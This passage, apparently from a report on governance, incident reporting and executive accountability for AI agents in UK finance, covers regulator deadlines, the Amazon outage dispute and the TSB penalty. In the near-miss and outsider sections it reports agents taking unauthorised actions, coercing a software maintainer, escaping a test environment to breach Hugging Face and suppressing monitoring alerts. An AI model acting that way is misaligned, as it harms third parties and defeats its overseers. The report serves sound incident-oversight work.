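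These models are now old, and newer ones may report their reasoning more faithfully. But a company investigator usually can't look inside the model to check, so it is safer to treat the agent's explanation as a lead and test it. PocketOS could rebuild the situation with dummy data and run the same task 100 times, 50 with the mismatched credential and 50 without. If the agent tried to delete a volume in six of the runs with the mismatch and none of the others, the mismatch probably contributed, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. The company could then change the instructions or remove the stray key and repeat the runs, which would also show whether the fix worked.

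## Explaining an incident to the board and the regulator

Suppose the faulty 2:50 update reached the refund agent on a Sunday in October, and the engineer on duty stopped the agent after 100 wrong refunds. On Monday morning, customers begin to complain about the agent's emails. The update had mixed those up too, so some people received another customer's name and address. The technology executive now has to explain the incident to the board, and probably to the data protection regulator, before anyone knows exactly what went wrong.

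### What the board asks

Directors will want to know whether the loss was within tolerance. At £20,000, it was below the £50,000 that the board accepts from one event. But the September report forecast £89,000 of losses for the year if nothing else went wrong. This loss raises the forecast to £109,000, above the annual tolerance of £100,000. An executive who gave the board only the first comparison would be accurate but misleading. Neither comparison covers the leaked addresses, which need a separate answer.

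They will also ask who accepted the risk. The board set the event tolerance, and the head of customer service and the technology executive agreed the hourly cap. Nobody accepted the risk of mixed-up emails, because nobody had thought of it, and the executive should say so. If management presents every loss as a risk somebody knowingly took, directors can't tell which risks anyone has considered.

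The board then needs to know what will change, in enough detail to check it. The executive could promise that by 1 November the payment system will suspend the agent at the eleventh £200 refund in a minute, instead of just alerting the engineer, and that a tester will have tried to get past this control by 8 November. "We have strengthened our controls" would be too vague to check. The directors must also decide whether to accept £109,000 for the year or have staff approve more refunds until January.

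### What a regulator asks

A regulator cares more about a company's customers than about the company's own money. It will ask what happened, who was harmed, when the company knew, and whether its controls matched its rules.

"When did you know?" can have several answers. The engineer knew about the wrong refunds at 2:56 on Sunday, but customer service first heard about a misdirected email at 9:10 on Monday. European data protection authorities treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, so the shop's time limit for reporting the breach probably runs from Monday. If the engineer had seen a wrong name in the log on Sunday and ignored it, the regulator could argue that the time limit started then. The shop therefore needs a record of who learned each fact and when, not just the engineer's note about the refunds.

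An investigator can compare the company's policy with its logs to see whether it followed its own rules. If the policy requires two people to test every update and the log lists only one, the company has broken its rule, even if the second tester would have missed the fault too. The FCA has found similar weaknesses in financial firms. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms deployed AI before setting up governance, so staff had no clear way to escalate problems. Others had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their records. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees their AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them.

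### Reporting before the facts are in

Most reporting deadlines expire before an investigation ends, and the law usually allows for this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company supply information in phases, and under new UK rules larger financial firms will file one report and update it. People may copy a guess from the first version into later ones until everybody treats it as a fact. The company can reduce that risk by marking how sure it is of each statement.

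| Statement in Tuesday's report | Status | Basis, and what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid 100 refunds in error | Confirmed | Payment system's own record |
| Between 12 and 100 customers received someone else's details | Estimate | 12 complaints so far, and 100 emails sent; staff will read all 100 by Wednesday |
| The 2:50 update caused both faults | Probable | Both began with the update; engineers are rerunning it on test data |
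| Somebody has misused an address | Unknown | Staff are contacting the customers; next report on Friday |

If the shop had reported "12 customers" and later found 70, it would have seemed to be hiding something. Saying "we have no evidence of misuse" when nobody has looked for any causes a similar problem.

One person should keep this list, and everything the company tells regulators, customers and journalists should come from it. When a statement turns out to be wrong, the next version should give the correction and the reason for it. Staff should keep the old version, because a regulator or court may ask for it.

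### Reporting deadlines

The same incident can trigger several duties. The table's UK dates and deadlines come from Mondaq's *Operational Resilience*, and its AI Act start dates come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The other entries follow the text of each law as adopted.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | The company that decides why and how to use the data; its suppliers must alert it without undue delay |
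| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A major incident in a financial firm's IT | First notice within 4 hours of classing it as major and 24 hours of becoming aware; second report within 72 hours of the first; final report a month after that | The financial firm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, such as a death or serious damage to property | 15 days after becoming aware at the latest; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The system's provider; a company using the system must tell the provider immediately |
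| US securities rules, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors ("material") | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The listed company, in a public filing |
| UK financial rules, from 18 March 2027 | Disruption to a service for outside users, or compromise of their data, above the regulator's threshold | 24 hours after deciding it is reportable, or 4 hours for payment providers; final update within 30 working days of resolution, and 60 at most | The regulated firm; smaller firms generally file one short report |

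UK data protection law has the same 72-hour limit as the GDPR, so the shop has until 9:10 on Thursday. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR limit to 96 hours and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches. A company should plan for 72 hours unless its lawyers confirm that the change is in force.

Reporting deadlines start at different moments. Under the US and UK financial rules, they run from a decision the company makes, which might tempt it to put the decision off. The US rule therefore requires companies to decide without unreasonable delay, and DORA adds a 24-hour limit that starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. The technology executive should record when the company considered whether each rule required a report, even if the answer was no.

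The AI Act's reporting duty covers only high-risk systems. The rules for most of these, including systems used in employment and education, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. In practice, the reporting duty probably begins on the same dates. A refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants usually is. A company that builds its own recruitment agent is the provider, so it can't leave the report to a supplier. Reports normally go to a national authority, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the EU's AI Office will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive serious-incident reports about them.

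Agent failures don't always meet these triggers. The US rule covers "unauthorized" events. The regulator said when adopting it in 2023 that these can include accidental exposure of data, although the word suggests hacking. The UK definition has a bigger gap. If an insurer's agent refuses 200 valid claims while the service runs normally and customers' data stays intact, the failure might not be a reportable incident.

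### Near misses

On 19 October 2026 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said that firms' incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers. Legal 500 describes this as an extension of existing rules on major incidents, and quotes Rusu calling near-miss reporting for agents both a regulatory and a national security priority.

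This is hard to reconcile with the UK rules that take effect five months later, which exempt near misses. *Operational incident and third party reporting incidents* explains that the exemption covers potential incidents that someone prevented and real ones the firm contained before they reached a reporting threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026) points out that the examples of good practice the FCA published alongside the speech create no new requirements either. A bank therefore knows what the FCA wants, but not which near misses count or how to report them. It could start logging them now and ask its supervisor which ones to send.

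A near miss can reveal a weak control that a count of losses would not show. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, describes tests in July by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, a stranger, refused, and that may have been the only thing that prevented harm in that case. Investigators found no harm from any of the runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary products.

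The article recommends recording the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the effects and how people contained the incident. A company should also record which control worked and what would have happened without it. The shop can use that estimate to choose which events to log, since its payment system may refuse thousands of harmless requests. August's fault cost £17,000. Without the hourly cap, a fault costing £4,000 a minute and lasting 22 minutes, the longest stop that quarter, would have cost £88,000. That exceeds the event tolerance, so the August fault belongs in the log even though the actual loss was acceptable.

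### The Amazon outages

In early 2026, Amazon disputed press accounts of its outages and the role of AI in them. The first outage was in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in mainland China.

In February the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption had lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said it was the second recent disruption involving an AI tool. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that three of them linked the earlier disruption to Q Developer, another Amazon product.

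Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted a live environment.

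*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March. On 5 March, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, used a weekly meeting on 10 March to examine what had gone wrong.

The Financial Times obtained the briefing note for that meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to Futurism, it listed "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" as a contributing factor. Roytburg adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring junior and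 mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied there was any such rule.

In its published rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, that AWS was not involved, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

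Amazon's internal documents described a broader change, according to a Business Insider report summarised by NDTV. For 90 days, engineers would need two people to review any change to about 335 critical systems. This doesn't necessarily contradict the denial, because the rule applied to every change rather than specifically to engineers using AI. But anyone who read only the denial would probably conclude that approvals had stayed the same.

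The documents also include figures that help Amazon's case. The incident on 2 March, which the AI tool Q partly triggered, lost about 120,000 orders. The one on 5 March lost 6.3 million after somebody made a change without following the formal documentation and approval process. If the figures are right and Amazon's account is accurate, about 98% of the orders lost on those two days were unrelated to AI.

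The early account has persisted anyway. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), attributes outages at both Amazon's online store and AWS to AI-assisted code. Amazon denies both points, but a researcher counting AI incidents from the monitor could repeat them without knowing Amazon disputes them. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* at least includes Amazon's reply alongside the internal documents.

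Amazon may have had a good reason to delete the reference to AI from the briefing note, since it maintains that most of the incidents had nothing to do with AI. But once both versions were public, the company had to explain the deletion as well as the outages. A dated note giving the reason for the edit would have helped it do so.

### Was it "user error, not AI"?

Amazon is right that access controls matter more than the agent's reasoning. An agent can delete only what its credentials allow, so a narrower role would have prevented the December outage whatever Kiro tried to do. Blaming "AI" might also have led managers to restrict one tool while leaving the same permissions available to every engineer.

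The argument that any tool could have caused the outage doesn't show that every tool was equally likely to cause it. Suppose an engineer with that role would wrongly delete a live environment once in 100,000 changes, and an agent once in 2,000. Narrowing the role's permissions would prevent all of these deletions, and having engineers make the changes instead of the agent would prevent 49 out of 50, so both the permissions and the agent would be causes. Amazon's two rebuttals don't compare error rates for engineers and agents, so they can't support its claim, quoted by Jacobs, that AI's involvement was a "coincidence".

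"User error" also poorly describes what went wrong on the human side. Amazon told reporters that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says the tools reportedly had operator-level permissions, and that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". Broad permissions and optional peer review are weaknesses in the company's controls, for which an executive is accountable. Amazon nearly acknowledged this in March, when it conceded that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

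Companies can also predict this kind of error. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools, 96% did not fully trust AI-assisted code, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. If about half of a company's engineers are likely to skip a check, management can't reasonably treat one skipped check as a personal lapse.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, and some of the employees who spoke to the Financial Times were unhappy about the pressure to use AI. Corey Quinn, whose company helps customers cut their AWS bills, writes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that he can't recall AWS demanding corrections about an ordinary outage. He concludes that Amazon is defending AI's reputation at its engineers' expense. He can't know Amazon's motives, but whatever they are, fear of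 blame could discourage engineers from reporting near misses.

If the Financial Times' account of the December outage is correct, a fuller explanation would be that an engineer used a coding agent with wider permissions than the job needed, the agent deleted a live environment, and nobody else had to approve the change. A board could then ask what the company had done about each of these, which it can't do if the explanation is only "user error" or "AI".

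### When outsiders investigate

If a company's agent harms another business, that business will probably have its own logs and may investigate too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI had been alerted, according to Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced its involvement, and later published a reconstruction from its own records.

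OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at its offices for a total of six days and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The report states near the start that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. It also says that OpenAI decided which period counted as part of the incident, 7 to 13 July.

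A company that hires an investigator should first settle the terms in writing, including who sets the scope, who can remove material and who decides whether to publish. It makes sense for a six-day investigation to cover only a short period, but it can't show whether something similar happened a month earlier. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the work. The shop could do this on a smaller scale by having internal audit or an outside engineer investigate any loss above the event tolerance, since the technology executive who approved the agent shouldn't judge that approval.

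An outside investigation doesn't prevent legal action. Alabama's attorney general opened an inquiry in August, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. California says OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

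California's complaint against OpenAI says the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested this claim, and the two numbers might be based on different definitions. A company can avoid this problem by keeping a single incident list, writing down what counts as an incident, and stating that definition whenever it publishes a total.

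California also cites OpenAI's own published findings about agents that could suppress monitoring alerts. In the same lawsuit, it accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, and publishing less would have made that accusation easier to support. Some lawyers will still conclude from California's use of the findings that a company should publish less.

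## How UK regulators judge a technology executive

When an AI agent harms customers of a British bank or insurer, two regulators can investigate the executive in charge as well as the company. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat their customers. Their rules for individuals don't apply to businesses such as online shops, but executives outside finance can still learn from a detailed decision the PRA published about a CIO who relied on a supplier's promise.

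### Named people and written duties

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A firm must put a named person in charge of each important part of its business, and regulators must approve that person before they start. These roles are called senior management functions, and each has a number. The firm itself certifies less senior staff whose work could do serious harm.

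No senior management function covers AI specifically. The FCA and PRA told MPs that they saw no need for one, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. It expects many firms to focus on function 24, the chief operations function, because its holder normally runs technology. The CIO of TSB Bank held function 18, which is for an executive who runs an area of the business but holds no other function. A CTO who reports to a chief operating officer may hold no function, in which case regulators would probably look to the chief operating officer first.

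Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what they are accountable for. The firm also keeps a map of how its managers divide the work. If a bank buys an AI agent, these documents should show whether the CIO is accountable for the supplier, the agent's decisions or both.

The FCA relaxed some paperwork rules from 24 April 2026, for instance by letting criminal records checks stay valid for six months instead of three, and it plans broader reforms. A bill would also remove the statutory requirement for statements of responsibilities, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Executives should keep a written record of their duties even if the requirement goes, because without one it is hard to show that a failure lay in a colleague's area.

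### What a regulator has to prove

The PRA's Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business they are responsible for complies with regulatory requirements. To prove a breach, the PRA must show that the person held a senior management function, that the problem lay in their area, and that they did not take reasonable steps to meet a requirement that applied there. To act against a manager under the separate "duty of responsibility" in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator must show that the firm itself broke a rule and that the manager responsible did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

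In TSB's case, the PRA asked whether the CIO's conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in that position. Two CIOs can therefore make different decisions and both act reasonably. The PRA also expects more care when a project is riskier.

A bad outcome alone is not a breach. Suppose two banks launch the same agent, and a hidden fault costs each bank's customers £50,000. One CIO had tested the agent on 1,000 past cases, capped its payments and arranged for staff to be available at night to stop it. The other had only forwarded the supplier's brochure to the board. Only the second CIO has obviously failed to take reasonable steps. That would be true even if the fault had never appeared, though the regulator would probably never have found out.

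Outcomes still matter in practice. The PRA investigated TSB's CIO because the bank's systems had failed, and it took the disruption into account when it set the penalty. An investigator who knows how a project ended will also see its warning signs more easily than the people running it did. Executives can protect themselves by keeping dated notes of what they knew, what they asked and why they went ahead.

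### The TSB migration

Carlos Abarca was TSB's CIO when the bank moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) gives the fullest account of his part in the move.

TSB had been renting its systems from its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell, which took over TSB in 2015, wanted TSB to use a British version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run it. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in October 2015.

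According to TSB's records, Abarca was accountable for the bank's information technology, for designing and managing the migration, and for identifying and reporting his department's risks in line with the bank's risk appetite. He shared responsibility for the PRA's outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but the relationship with SABIS was his responsibility. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's systems unstable and harm customers.

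TSB first planned to migrate in November 2017. It fell behind, postponed the move and adopted a new plan with 15 principles, mostly about testing, to reduce the risk. By January 2018 the new plan was also late. TSB's risk staff warned that an April migration would depart from three of the principles.

TSB went ahead with the migration over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, after which it could not practically return to the Lloyds systems. The data transferred successfully, but technology failed in the branches and in online, mobile and telephone banking. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve them until December. It paid £32.7 million in redress, and the PRA and FCA fined it a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

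### The supplier's letter

SABIS relied on 85 other companies, with which TSB had no direct contracts, and considered four of them critical. On 4 April 2018, SABIS asked those four to confirm they were ready. Three replied by the next day. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds platform run by another supplier.

SABIS wrote to Abarca on 5 April, before it had heard from the fourth company and before all the tests were complete. It wrote of the unfinished tests, "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". The PRA concluded that the letter and the four companies' confirmations were partly statements of intention or expectation, not fact. All but one came with caveats about unfinished work.

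The remaining tests finished on 17 April, and Abarca's assurance to the board is dated the same day. He had not asked SABIS for an updated letter or for new confirmations from the four companies. He also had not checked whether SABIS had critically assessed what the companies told it.

His assurance about SABIS was a single paragraph, in which he wrote that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed that it "will have performed" its obligations. He ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon," but did not explain why. SABIS's letter was in an online store of evidence but not in the board's papers, so directors who read all 972 pages of the memo recommending the migration would not have seen how SABIS had worded its promise.

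The PRA also criticised Abarca for not ensuring that TSB formally reassessed SABIS. The bank had moved some services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them had problems. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the faults and that recovery had been too slow. That month the chief risk officer warned the board that TSB still could not see the full risk from SABIS and its suppliers.

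This was arguably a worse failing than the letter, because a reassessment in October would have left TSB six months to change its plan. A more careful letter in April would have reached the board only days before the migration.

### The penalty and the points in Abarca's favour

The PRA based the penalty on Abarca's income of £777,356.86 in the tax year before the migration. It took 15% of that income, about £116,600, to reflect the seriousness of the breach. Abarca settled early, so the PRA cut the penalty by 30% to £81,620, or about five and a half weeks' income.

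The PRA did not find that Abarca had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly. He had cooperated with the investigation and had no disciplinary record with the PRA, but it decided that neither justified a lower penalty. It acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration in 2017, and that he and TSB had always believed the bank would not migrate until it was ready. It also noted that TSB had kept talking to SABIS and its critical suppliers before the migration.

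The PRA attributed the technical failures mainly to configuration, capacity and coding, and found that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption. It did not say that better supervision would have prevented the disruption. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

### If the supplier had been selling an agent

The TSB case involved a move to conventional banking software, not AI. Regulators may since have acted against an individual over AI, but neither National Law Review nor Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) mentions such a case in its summary of the FCA's recent work on AI. The FCA and PRA don't usually announce investigations of individuals while they are under way, so there could be one the public doesn't know about. For now, the TSB case is a useful guide to how a regulator might reason.

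Suppose a bank wants to use a supplier's agent to settle disputed card payments of up to £100. The board will tolerate mistakes in 1% of cases. The supplier writes that the agent has done well in tests so far, that the remaining tests should finish before launch, and that the developer of the underlying model is confident it can handle the volume. The CIO tells the board that the agent is ready.

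| At TSB | With the agent | What the CIO could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's letter partly stated expectations | The supplier "expects" an error rate below 1% | Test 1,000 past disputes and report the result, such as three errors |
| Abarca did not check how SABIS had assessed other companies' assurances | The supplier passes on the model developer's confidence | Ask what the supplier checked, and test the agent at the busiest expected volume |
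| The board did not see the letter | The board reads only that the agent is ready | Attach the letter and mark each unfinished test |
| Early problems did not lead to a formal reassessment | Staff treat errors in a trial as isolated faults | Reassess the supplier before giving the agent more work |

Three errors in 1,000 cases would put the true error rate between about 0.06% and 0.87%, at the 95% confidence level. The board could compare that range with its 1% tolerance, whereas "ready" is too vague to compare with it.

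The analogy is weaker in some respects. TSB moved most of its services in one weekend and could not go back, but a bank can give an agent one dispute in a hundred, compare its decisions with staff decisions and stop it if necessary. A CIO can therefore take reasonable steps more easily, and is harder to defend if they give the agent every dispute on the first day because of a letter.

A bank may also have less influence over its suppliers than TSB had over SABIS, which belonged to the same group. A large model developer may ignore a small bank's questions. The PRA would probably not accept this as a complete excuse, because it says senior managers cannot outsource their responsibilities and firms must be able to see into their supply chains. But the CIO could tell the board what the bank doesn't know, and restrict the agent to work where the bank could bear the consequences of a mistake.

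### A model that changes every week

The biggest difference is that an agent may change after the board approves it. If the supplier updates the model every Monday, even a letter that stated only facts, written after every test was complete, would describe a version the bank would stop using within a week.

If each update had a 2% chance of pushing the error rate above 1%, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one of 26 updates did so. A board that approved the agent in January and next reviewed it in July would be taking a considerable risk, even though each update was probably safe.

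The PRA's reasoning about SABIS is still useful because the PRA expected TSB to reassess its supplier as new evidence appeared. A new model version is a good reason to reassess an agent. But a CIO cannot work out from the TSB decision how many tests to run each week, or which changes are too small to matter.

The CIO could promise the board that the bank will use only versions of the agent that pass a set test, instead of assuring it that the agent is ready. The bank would test each new version on a fresh sample of past disputes before letting it handle a customer's. If the new version failed, the bank would keep the old one or, if the supplier had withdrawn that, give the work to staff. According to The Paypers, the FCA has said that agents need "continuous, conditional assurance", which this arrangement would provide.

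The sample has to be large enough that an acceptable version rarely fails by chance. If the whole estimated range for a version's error rate had to stay below 1%, the version could make no more than three errors in 1,000 disputes. A version with a true error rate of 0.3% would fail that test about one week in three, and staff would soon stop taking failures seriously. With 5,000 disputes, the limit would be 36 errors, and the same version would almost never fail.

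### Where Mills expects the regime to strain

The Mills Review concluded in July 2026 that the Senior Managers Regime still works. No firm argued for changing the regime's model of accountability, though many wanted to know how to comply as they automated more. The review found that the regime works well while people use AI as a tool, work alongside it or take its advice. If people only approve an agent's actions, accountability stays clear but oversight becomes harder, and if they only observe, a firm may struggle to show that anybody had meaningful control.

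This could be unfair to executives, who might have to answer for actions nobody foresaw. It could also leave customers with nobody to hold responsible. If a bank's agent makes a bad lending decision after a change to a supplier's model, the regulator may not be able to establish whose failure it was. Nobody can sue or prosecute the agent itself, because AI systems have no legal personality in the UK.

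Mills also gives a reason to keep individuals accountable. A company racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growth. A personally accountable senior manager has more reason to object, since the company's profits would not protect their own record.

Mills recommends that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show they took reasonable steps. Useful evidence would include monitoring of how the AI behaves, testing that continues after launch, controls that detect when the AI exceeds its limits, and a process for dealing with the findings. Mills also suggests that better assurance tools and less opaque models could ease the problem.

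An observer's control may be easier to prove than Mills implies, at least for financial losses. Suppose the card-dispute agent makes 2,000 payments in a day without anyone reading them. The CIO can still show that a tested cap limited each payment to £100, that another limited the hourly total, and that an engineer could stop the agent. It is much harder to show that the 2,000 decisions were fair to customers, because the bank would need to check samples and compare results for different groups, and could still miss an unfair pattern.

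### The Treasury Committee and the FCA's examples

Parliament's Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the financial regulators, was less satisfied than Mills. In January 2026 it criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" and said they were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review*.

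The FCA's David Geale had said that people in financial firms were "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. Aveni (2026), which sells AI to financial firms, reports that the committee also asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expected from senior managers. Davidson (2026) reports in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that legal experts were making similar requests at the time.

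In March the FCA promised to publish examples of good and poor practice in response to one of the committee's recommendations. It published 20 short case studies on 19 October, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The examples cover AI that a firm builds itself, buys from a supplier or finds embedded in another system, as well as tools that help staff make decisions.

Some firms relied on suppliers' assurances about AI without challenging or testing them, National Law Review reports. This example of poor practice closely resembles the TSB case. Another firm built a product around a single model and had to redesign it when that model was retired. The FCA contrasted this with a firm that designed its service not to depend on one provider.

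According to Lewis Silkin, the FCA also warned that human review can give firms false comfort or become a box-ticking exercise. The FCA expects firms to decide who is accountable and set up escalation routes and compliance controls before they deploy agents, and it encourages them to keep an inventory of them. The Paypers reports that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed, which is the main danger with a model that changes every week.

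Good practice for senior managers includes taking responsibility for AI in their own area from the design stage and seeking expert help where they need it. According to Mondaq, compliance, risk and audit staff should have the expertise to challenge the use of AI and the authority to intervene.

These examples only partly answer the committee's request. They show what kinds of steps the FCA wants, but the law firms' summaries include no measure of how much assurance is enough. A CIO who tests an agent on 1,000 cases every month can't tell whether the FCA would have expected 5,000 every week.

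The FCA has good reasons not to set a single figure for all firms. A small insurer that uses AI to summarise letters needs far less testing than a bank whose agent makes payments, and any figure might soon be out of date. The FCA says that firms should respond in proportion to their own risks, and that it will update the examples as the technology changes. But the TSB decision shows executives only what falls short, so the FCA could help them by publishing a worked case in which an agent harmed customers even though the senior manager had taken reasonable steps.

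The examples may affect how regulators judge individuals, even though they are not rules. Once the FCA has publicly criticised firms for accepting suppliers' assurances without testing them, a CIO who does the same will find it harder to argue that this was a reasonable response than an executive who did it in 2024.

The FCA has also indicated that it does not intend to pursue every mistake, only egregious failures that firms do not deal with, according to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services*. Legal 500 reports that its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee in October that the FCA's priority was to use its existing powers fully and that it was not asking for new ones over AI. The FCA's approach should reassure executives who find and fix problems quickly, but it does not give them a legal defence. The PRA also makes its own decisions, and it penalised Abarca without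 finding him reckless.

### Can managers answer for AI they can't explain?

HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some people in the industry argue that holding senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand is too burdensome. A model's developer often can't explain exactly why it produced a particular answer, and a bank's CIO is even less likely to be able to.

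The FCA says it is reasonable to expect a senior manager to have some understanding of a model. In the October examples, it said that managers need not be experts in every technical detail, but must understand enough to oversee the model's use and challenge the people running it.

The TSB case supports the FCA's position. The PRA's criticisms of Abarca concerned questions that a manager with no programming experience could have asked, such as which tests were unfinished, what the other companies had actually confirmed and whether SABIS had checked their claims. The PRA did not penalise him for failing to find a coding error. Similarly, the CIO of a bank with a card-dispute agent can find out what the agent is allowed to do, how often it is wrong and how quickly staff can stop it, even if the CIO does not know why the model accepted one £80 claim and refused another.

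The objection is stronger when a customer needs a reason. The FCA's examples of good practice include making sure that AI decisions can be explained. If nobody at the bank can explain why the agent refuses some claims, the CIO should let it approve claims and have it send the rest to staff. The bank would save less time, but a person could give a reason to each customer whose claim is refused.

It would also be unfair to blame an executive for every change a supplier makes without warning. The FCA recommends that firms consider negotiating a right to notice of model updates. Suppose the bank's CIO obtained that right, but the supplier changed the model overnight without notice. The bank's monitoring detected a rise in errors the next morning, and staff stopped the agent within an hour. Some customers would still lose money, and the bank would have to compensate them. But on the PRA's reasoning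 in the TSB case, the CIO would probably have taken reasonable steps.

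## Duties of technology executives under other laws

Outside British finance, most laws put the main duty on the company, so a technology executive may face no personal penalty for a harmful AI agent even when the company pays a large one. The executive usually becomes liable for something narrower, such as ignoring a known problem or hiding it from an investigator.

| Law | The company's position | When the executive is personally exposed |
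|---|---|---|
| Delaware company law | It suffers the loss and owns the claim | Knowingly ignoring warnings, or making no real effort to monitor |
| US federal criminal and securities law | It must not obstruct investigators or mislead investors | Personally concealing a crime, obstructing an investigation or committing fraud |
| California's AI defence law | It cannot blame the AI's autonomy | Only if some other law makes the executive liable |
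| EU financial resilience rules (DORA) | It must manage technology risk | If national law holds that person responsible for the breach |
| EU AI Act | It must oversee high-risk systems and keep their logs | Not directly, since the duties fall on the company |
| Australia's Financial Accountability Regime | It must register accountable executives and cut their bonuses if they fail | Failing to take reasonable steps, among other duties |

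### Delaware's duty of oversight

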